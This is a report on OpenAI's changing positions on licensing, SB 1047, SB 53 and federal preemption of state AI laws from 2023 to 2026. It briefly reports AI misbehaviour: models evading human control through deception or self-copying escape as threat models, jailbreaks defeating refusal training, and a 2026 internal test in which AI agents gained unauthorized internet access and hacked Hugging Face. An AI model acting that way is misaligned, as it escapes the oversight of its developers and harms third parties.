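# OpenAI's position on licensing and regulating frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

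## 2023: OpenAI staff and executives argue for licensing frontier models

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has been part of a debate since 2023, mostly in Washington and California, over how far governments should control the development and release of the most capable AI models. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license such models, and several OpenAI staff helped write a paper on how licensing could work. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from very large models. In May 2025 Altman told senators he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 OpenAI again supported mandatory rules, but ones that would not let the government block a model.

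In this debate, a frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Licensing requires a developer to have government permission before developing or widely releasing such a model. It usually gives a government body approval power, the legal authority to permit or block a model's release. A law can require pre-release evaluation, meaning tests of a model before the public gets it, but leave the release decision to the company.

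### The case for regulating frontier models

The most detailed argument from people at OpenAI came in July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper focused on foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control through deception. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues did not think any deployed model had reached that point, but because nobody could reliably predict which model would, they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might.

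"Frontier AI Regulation" named three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software. One was that models can develop unexpected capabilities. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and the range of possible tasks is too wide to test exhaustively. Capabilities can also improve after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Fine-tuning (further training on specialized data) and access to tools such as a search engine can also add to a model's abilities long after its developer tested it.

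Another was deployment safety, since developers could not reliably stop people from using a released model to cause harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. A tool that writes good advertising copy also writes good propaganda, and the harm often depends on context that the developer never sees.

The remaining problem was proliferation. In 2023, creating one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. Thieves can also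 steal a model before its release, which is a reason to regulate development as well.

The proposal had three parts. Developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would write safety standards together, with government support, and keep revising them. Disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers would keep regulators informed about frontier AI development. The third part was a mechanism to make developers comply with the standards.

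On the content of those standards the paper is fairly specific. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends, and outside experts would examine it too. The results would then determine how the model could be released:

- If the assessment found no severe risk, frontier regulation would add no restrictions.
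- If it found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers or limits on fine-tuning.
- If the developer could not mitigate severe risks with high confidence, it should not deploy the model, and should consider deleting it.

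After release, the developer would regularly repeat a lighter version of the assessment, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. For frontier models in particular, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested assessing risks before training and a rule against large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

A company could do all of this voluntarily. The important question for OpenAI's later positions is whether a government should be able to require it, and at what stage.

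### Four ways to enforce the standards

The mildest option was self-regulation. Companies would certify, through their own or third-party schemes, that they followed shared standards, which governments would help the industry agree on. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would lay useful groundwork for formal rules but would probably not be enough for frontier models.

A supervisory authority with penalties would go further. Legislators would make the standards mandatory, and the authority could demand information, inspect sites, require audits, publish the names of violators and fine them. In egregious cases it could shut a company out of the market. Financial regulators already have similar powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can bar people from serving as directors of public companies. The drawback is that such an authority mostly punishes violations after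 they happen, and Anderljung and colleagues were worried about models whose harms would be too serious to remedy afterwards.

Under a deployment license, a developer would need government permission before widely releasing each new frontier model, and would get and keep that permission by showing that it met the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to the rules for drugs, which companies can sell only after proper testing. They noted that a government could instead license the company, which might be looser in practice, because a licensed firm could perhaps release several models without a new decision on each.

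Drug regulators have established trial methods, but according to the paper, evaluations of frontier models in 2023 were at an early stage and relied heavily on improvised, qualitative techniques. A licensing agency created that summer would have had few agreed tests on which to base a refusal.

A development license, the strictest option, would apply before or during training. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting one alongside a deployment license. Someone could steal or leak a model before release. Developers often use a model internally and test it with crowdworkers before releasing it, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model widely, and instead use it to develop products to sell. To hold the license, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess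 the risks before each new training run.

Governments seldom require permission this early, but the paper gave two precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing and fly under special restrictions, because the research itself creates significant risks. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, undergo security risk assessments, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. In both cases the danger exists before any product is on the market, and Anderljung and colleagues thought the same would be true of frontier models.

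"Frontier AI Regulation" presented licensing as one option among several and did not call for it in 2023. The paper described licensing as "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of the day could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. It also made no definite recommendation on which models a license should cover. One simple option it discussed, along with alternatives, was to cover any foundation model that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train, perhaps more than any model up to then.

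Anderljung and colleagues also warned that rules written too early could entrench a poor understanding of the technology and even burden research on AI safety. Regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The paper's suggested defenses included independent expertise and a mandatory waiting period before former regulators could work for regulated companies. It also cautioned that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents", and that licensing in particular could concentrate power in the firms that held the licenses. To counter this, Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to subsidize compliance for smaller developers and act against abuses of market dominance. They also worried that governments might abuse the power to restrict models.

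### Did the paper speak for OpenAI?

Five of the 24 authors had ties to OpenAI. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage gave it as their affiliation. Gillian Hadfield listed it alongside the University of Toronto and two other institutes, and Yonadav Shavit, of Harvard, contributed as an independent contractor for OpenAI. The note under the author list names Leung, O'Keefe and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, as having the leading role in writing, research, convening and direction.

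The same note includes a disclaimer that authorship does not "entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" or imply endorsement by an author's employer. This was a sensible precaution, since the paper also had authors at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But OpenAI published the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its own website on July 6, 2023, with the disclaimer attached, which shows little more than a willingness to be associated with the argument. The company's own statements from the preceding weeks are better evidence of its position.

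On May 16, 2023, Altman opened his testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee by saying that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He told the senators that his written statement, which OpenAI later posted as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), also covered safety requirements for the most powerful models, ways of updating safety measures, and global coordination.

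Altman gave his most concrete answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. He said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" that could also revoke licenses. He would also set safety standards, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its license, Altman said it clearly should have that power.

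This was a more direct request for an approval power than anything in the paper. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define the scope, he said that computing power would be the easiest threshold but that he preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He opposed the six-month pause on training more powerful systems that an open letter had recently called for, and argued for audits and safety standards instead.

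On June 12, OpenAI put its support for licensing in writing in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for views on AI accountability. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported "the development of registration and licensing requirements", but only for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". OpenAI wrote that it "could be appropriate to consider disclosure and registration expectations for training processes" likely to produce such models. It also wrote that developers "could be required to receive a license to create highly capable foundation models" if those models were likely to exceed the capabilities of models already shown to be safe. License holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. The company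 also suggested licensing requirements for computing providers as a further means of enforcement.

The word "create" shows that OpenAI, in its own name, was discussing a development license, the strictest of the paper's four options. Its language was conditional, and it said many design questions remained open, but it went at least as far on this point as its researchers did a few weeks later. Both texts illustrate licensing with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in that order, and I would be surprised if they had no drafters or drafts in common.

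Ten days after the NTIA submission, Altman (2023) used almost the same wording in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, this time supporting "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements". He said the open questions included how to define the models covered precisely and how to avoid burdening smaller firms with unnecessary regulation.

### Objections in 2023

Criticism already centered on the burden on smaller firms. At the May hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who himself favored licensing, warned of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players", because only large companies can afford to comply. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency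 and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and was friendly to Altman, said the companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Soon after, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* described the licensing proposal as not "ready for prime time".

Altman replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with a lighter framework for startups, researchers and open-source projects. A threshold would spare most small companies, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to cross it and get a license from an agency whose standards the incumbents had probably helped shape. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build models at the leading edge, and that this concentration had dangers but made the companies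 easier to watch.

Open models raised a harder problem, because a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. Anderljung and colleagues called open-sourcing "an important public good", but thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous frontier models until developers could show that doing so was safe. Someone could also take an open model trained with slightly less than the licensing threshold of 10^26 operations and train it further until it exceeded the threshold. They therefore raised the possibility of minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that computing power. Those requirements would apply to developers whom Altman had said he wanted to leave alone.

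Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, a research institute that aims to make deep learning more accessible, debated the paper with Anderljung and O'Keefe in GovAI's webinar *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* that summer. The other discussant was Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Howard and Solaiman had both already given the authors feedback on the paper's ideas.

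Another objection concerned OpenAI's sincerity. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time on June 20, 2023, reported that the company had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. Time based the report on documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, OpenAI repeatedly told European officials in 2022 that they should not class its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high risk". That label would have brought legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

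OpenAI argued that risk depends on use. In a September 2022 white paper quoted by the International Business Times, the company wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also pointed to safeguards already in place, such as usage policies, monitoring and gradual release. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, the text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, included amendments OpenAI had proposed, though negotiators still had to settle the final law. A spokesperson told Time that OpenAI had provided its overview and comments at the request of EU policymakers.

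The lobbying took place about eight months before Altman's testimony and concerned products already on the market, whereas he asked for licenses on more capable future models. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, but the exemption OpenAI wanted was for general-purpose systems and would presumably have covered GPT-3's successors as well. A European Commission source told Time that the company had worried about overregulation and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". By the following May, OpenAI was proposing to the Senate that a new agency license future models.

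## 2024: OpenAI opposes California's SB 1047

Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman had asked for. In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law. OpenAI came out against it on August 21, six days after Wiener's office announced amendments that weakened it. The legislature passed the bill a week later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Whether OpenAI had reversed itself depends largely on how SB 1047 compared with what the company's executives and staff had proposed in 2023.

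### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same number of operations as a possible threshold in 2023. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have gone below the dollar minimums.

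The duties all concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not count.

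Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed protections against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state attorney general, who could have asked for the full version. The shutdown requirement, which the press called a kill switch, applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control, so the developer of an open model would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

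Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Theft of a model's weights would have counted, for example, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

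SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported a violation or a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The Markup (2024) reported that in June, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter on the subject, an Assembly committee recommended widening these protections, and legislators later did so.

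The attorney general would have enforced the law in court. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have approved the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance.

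### What Wiener had already removed

Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. One would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers' compliance, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The August amendments removed the division and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the other changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would owe "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and would record specific tests before release instead of before training.

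The biggest change was to enforcement. The final text roughly limits financial penalties to cases where critical harm is imminent or has already happened, which excludes cases based on negligent safety practices alone. It lists injunctions separately, without that condition, and Calvin wrote that the bar for an injunction was high but "reachable when truly necessary". Brookings, which says the AI developer Anthropic asked for the amendment, slightly overstates the change by describing it as a limit on when the attorney general could sue at all.

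### A comparison with the 2023 licensing proposals

SB 1047 included much of what the 2023 paper had proposed, but no license.

| | Anderljung and colleagues | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers, experts and consumer representatives write shared standards, which may become law | Each developer writes its own protocol, and a state agency issues guidance |
| Information for government | Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection | Published protocols and audit reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
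| Outside scrutiny | Experts examine the model itself, particularly before release | An auditor checks once a year that the developer follows the law |
| Release of a dangerous model | The developer should not deploy it | The developer may not release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Penalties | A regulator can fine developers and, in egregious cases, shut them out of the market | The attorney general can sue for penalties and injunctions |
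| License to deploy | An option for the highest-risk models | None |
| License to develop | A possible addition to a deployment license | None, though some duties begin before training |

Under SB 1047, a developer would have chosen its own tests, assessed its own model and decided whether to release it. It would have had up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The attorney general would have received the safety protocol before training began, but no official would have had to approve it. The Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance but not individual models.

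SB 1047 therefore resembled the paper's supervisory authority with penalties, in a fairly weak form, rather than a licensing law. The state would have had to go to court to enforce it, could have stopped a release only with an injunction, and could not have collected penalties from the developer until there was harm or an imminent threat. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported the bill but wrote that it "does remarkably little" (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*).

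OpenAI had been willing to go further in 2023, when it suggested licensing both developers and computing providers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. It would not have required operators or developers to get a license.

### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

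Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's opposition in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). He supported the goal of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but argued that federal authorities should regulate them because they affect national security and competition with other countries.

Kwon mainly argued that risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons belonged with federal bodies that had the relevant expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department. If states competed with them for scarce specialists, he wrote, the country would end up with "less effective and more fragmented policy". He also argued that decisions about open models involved export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

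This argument has some merit, since California has no intelligence agencies and few people anywhere can test a model for biological weapons risk. But SB 1047 relied a good deal on federal work. Developers had to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the state's guidance and audit rules had to be consistent with that guidance. The state also needed fewer specialists once the Frontier Model Division was gone.

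Kwon also argued on economic grounds that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while a single federal framework would help the United States set global standards and stay ahead of China. He warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

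Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the law would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. A developer could have escaped the law only by giving up the California market, which seems unlikely. The concern about a patchwork of state laws was more serious, because other states might have passed different ones. SB 1047 would have yielded to federal law where the two conflicted, but that would have helped only once Congress had acted.

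Kwon still wanted states to pass targeted laws on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and to help build data centers and power plants. At the federal level, he praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and listed three bills that OpenAI supported, one to give the AI Safety Institute statutory backing, one to widen access to computing and data for research, and one to fund AI education. As he described them, none of the bills would have required a company to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

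The preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request to the US Senate. Anderljung and colleagues had expressly declined to say which agency should enforce the standards. But Kwon did not mention licensing, which OpenAI had supported for future models 14 months earlier, or propose any federal equivalent of the duties in SB 1047.

Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill, and that SB 1047 only required large developers to do what they had already promised. His first claim is overstated, because Kwon said that the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models had national security implications, and that federal agencies were better placed to manage those risks. He objected to state oversight of the protocols, but not to their required contents or to the thresholds, shutdown capability, audits,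 72-hour deadline or whistleblower rules.

The second claim is mostly right. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety and testing. Kwon and Wiener both pointed to these commitments, Kwon as evidence that federal efforts were already working. They disagreed about whether a state should be able to enforce them.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) grouped OpenAI with Google, Meta and industry associations that objected to regulating the development of models rather than their harmful uses. Kwon did not make that argument in his letter, and it would have been awkward for OpenAI to make because the company had discussed requiring licenses to create models.

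### Former employees and the paper's authors

The day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders in support of the bill. William Saunders, from the technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, from the policy staff, had both left earlier that year, as Fortune (2024) reported in May. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its opposition to the bill left them "disappointed but not surprised". They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

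They wrote in their letter that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, that it had suffered a major security breach, and that it had made departing employees promise never to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. These are reasons to distrust voluntary commitments in general and have little to do with the details of SB 1047.

They also told Kwon that the federal measures he cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They argued that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules and could override California's if it ever did. OpenAI had also predicted an exodus over the European Union's AI Act, they wrote, and none had followed. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes (not all of which they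 liked) and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred to Kwon's letter. The letter gives a reason for opposing a state law in particular, but it does not address Saunders and Kokotajlo's point that the federal alternatives would not have bound the company to anything similar.

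More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also supported the bill, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield, Cullen O'Keefe and Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote the 2023 paper while affiliated with OpenAI, do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047.

Brundage left OpenAI on October 23, 2024, about three weeks after the veto, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). He had most recently advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company was for more powerful AI. Maginative's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* gives his main reasons as growing constraints on publishing his research and a wish to be an independent voice on AI policy. He planned to start a nonprofit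 that would work on safety regulation, among other subjects. These reasons suggest some friction over what he could say while at OpenAI, but they are not evidence of what he thought about SB 1047.

### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to its encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight of California's members of Congress had already urged Newsom to veto it.

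In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

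Newsom's objection differed from OpenAI's, and it also applies to the 2023 paper. Anderljung and colleagues had left specialized models out of their definition, even dangerous ones such as a model for designing toxic compounds, because they thought narrower laws would suit them better. They agreed that computing power was a crude measure that regulators should refine over time. But a law based on where a model is used would have been a poor fit for models whose uses nobody can foresee. Newsom's reasoning is closer to OpenAI's 2022 argument to European officials about GPT-3.

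Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but sided with Wiener on the company's main argument. He disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. His narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements.

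The argument over the veto resumed in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained unauthorized internet access and hacked Hugging Face. A state official said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, while Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. He may well be right, because SB 53's reporting rules cover only incidents outside an evaluation, whereas SB 1047 had no such limit and expressly included models acting autonomously without a user's request. The attorney general would still have had to show that the hack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which is harder to judge. Lofgren told Mission Local that she did not regret opposing the bill. Representative Ro Khanna did not regret his opposition either, and still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

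## 2025: OpenAI asks for relief from state laws and rejects approval before release

After the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect it from similar laws in any state. On March 13, 2025, it proposed that state rules on frontier model security should not apply to companies that voluntarily worked with federal testers. Two months later Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, told senators that a heavy-handed system of government approval for AI would be "disastrous". California still passed a narrower law, SB 53, that September, and accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed it.

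### Federal preemption

Under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is known as federal preemption. Congress can also specify in a statute which kinds of state law it displaces. The scope of preemption then depends on the wording Congress chooses, according to Just Security.

Congress would find it difficult to word a law overriding state AI rules, as Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favored OpenAI's request, explained in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). "AI" has no agreed definition, so a broad statute might displace state rules on ordinary software, while a narrow one might miss the laws it was meant to override. Congress would also have to decide whether to displace every state AI law or only those on a particular subject, such as training and testing frontier models,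 and whether to set federal standards in their place or simply forbid the states to act.

### Testing in exchange for relief

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's submission, Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the government. The Commerce Department would run the framework, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and companies would have a single "front door" to federal agencies.

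Companies that joined would keep the government informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and agencies would set up facilities on secure federal premises to test the models. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

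Lehane was blunter in a Bloomberg interview that Insurance Journal republished. He said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff", which in his view would be nowhere near as good as federal oversight.

The exchange favored the companies. Lehane did not propose letting the Commerce Department delay or refuse a release, and he did not say what a company would have to do if the tests found a serious danger. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

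One of Lehane's reasons was the number of state bills, 781 so far that year, which he said risked "bogging down innovation". He also argued that state laws would help China, because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones and so would raise costs only for the American ones. He said R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released, was at best on par with several American models but showed that the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

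Lehane wrote of relief from all 781 bills, but the preemption he specified covered only rules on frontier model security and would probably not have affected most of the bills. Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, published in The Verge, reported that the count had reached 893 within days. The bills ranged from political deception to the use of AI in running utilities during natural disasters, and some promoted AI.

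That narrower request is easier to defend. The Carnegie Endowment argued in September 2025 that preempting all state AI laws was probably unnecessary, but that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, a national industry in which the federal government was building expertise. It also found that only a few states were considering rules for AI developers, mostly about transparency, so the patchwork of state laws seems a less urgent problem than Lehane suggested.

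Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that OpenAI's preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen added that the proposal included no national framework to replace the state laws. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. Lehane's remark to Bloomberg about the quality of federal oversight partly answers their criticism, but that oversight would have covered only companies that volunteered for it. Ball later announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

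In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress, so the White House alone could not grant OpenAI's main request. In December, President Trump promised an executive order to preempt state AI laws. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) suggested that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal foundation with the footnote.

### Altman returns to the Senate

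On May 8, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said SB 1047 would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". He then asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press.

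Cruz misdescribed the bill, since SB 1047 did not require anyone to approve a model. He also said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses had passed it by wide margins.

Some accounts of the answer are also misleading. Cruz had asked about government approval, not testing by developers, but Lima-Strong wrote in his introduction to the transcript that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its models. Later in the hearing, Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that external testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Hickenlooper had asked about voluntary evaluations, so this does not show that Altman would have accepted mandatory ones.

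When Altman explained why requiring approval would be disastrous, he talked mostly about other restrictions. He said that AI needs computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restricted any of them, people would use better products from elsewhere. He came closer to discussing approval when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU" because of the long process before a model could be released there.

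Altman supported some regulation. Senator Brian Schatz said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good", Altman replied. But he said it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he "learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should be based on risk. He was also willing to have a government body adopt technical standards, provided the industry worked them out first. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

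Altman was firmer on state laws, telling Senator Cynthia Lummis that it would be "quite bad" to comply with 50 different sets of rules and that he wanted "one federal framework that is light touch". When Cruz asked the witnesses about a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption, Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

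Within days, the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models and systems. Mowshowitz objected that Congress would be blocking state laws without offering any of its own. The ban was far broader than the preemption OpenAI had asked for in its March submission. The Senate voted the ban down in July.

The licensing agency Altman had asked for in 2023 would have required a form of prior approval. Because Cruz had used the phrase "heavy-handed", Altman could have said that a lighter version would be acceptable, but he did not.

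Altman had also told senators in 2023 that licensing should begin when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement to the committee, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Trump was president. By his earlier standard, the case for preparing a licensing system had become more pressing, but the statement did not mention one. It was mainly about the benefits of AI, the infrastructure it needed and the importance of American leadership, with a short passage on safety that cited OpenAI's own testing and transparency.

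### Explanations for the change

Several writers contrasted the hearing with the one in 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, pointed out that the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, whereas senators in 2023 had mostly asked about safety. She also reported that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left OpenAI by the summer of 2024, and that nearly 20 percent of its employees worked in sales by the time of the hearing.

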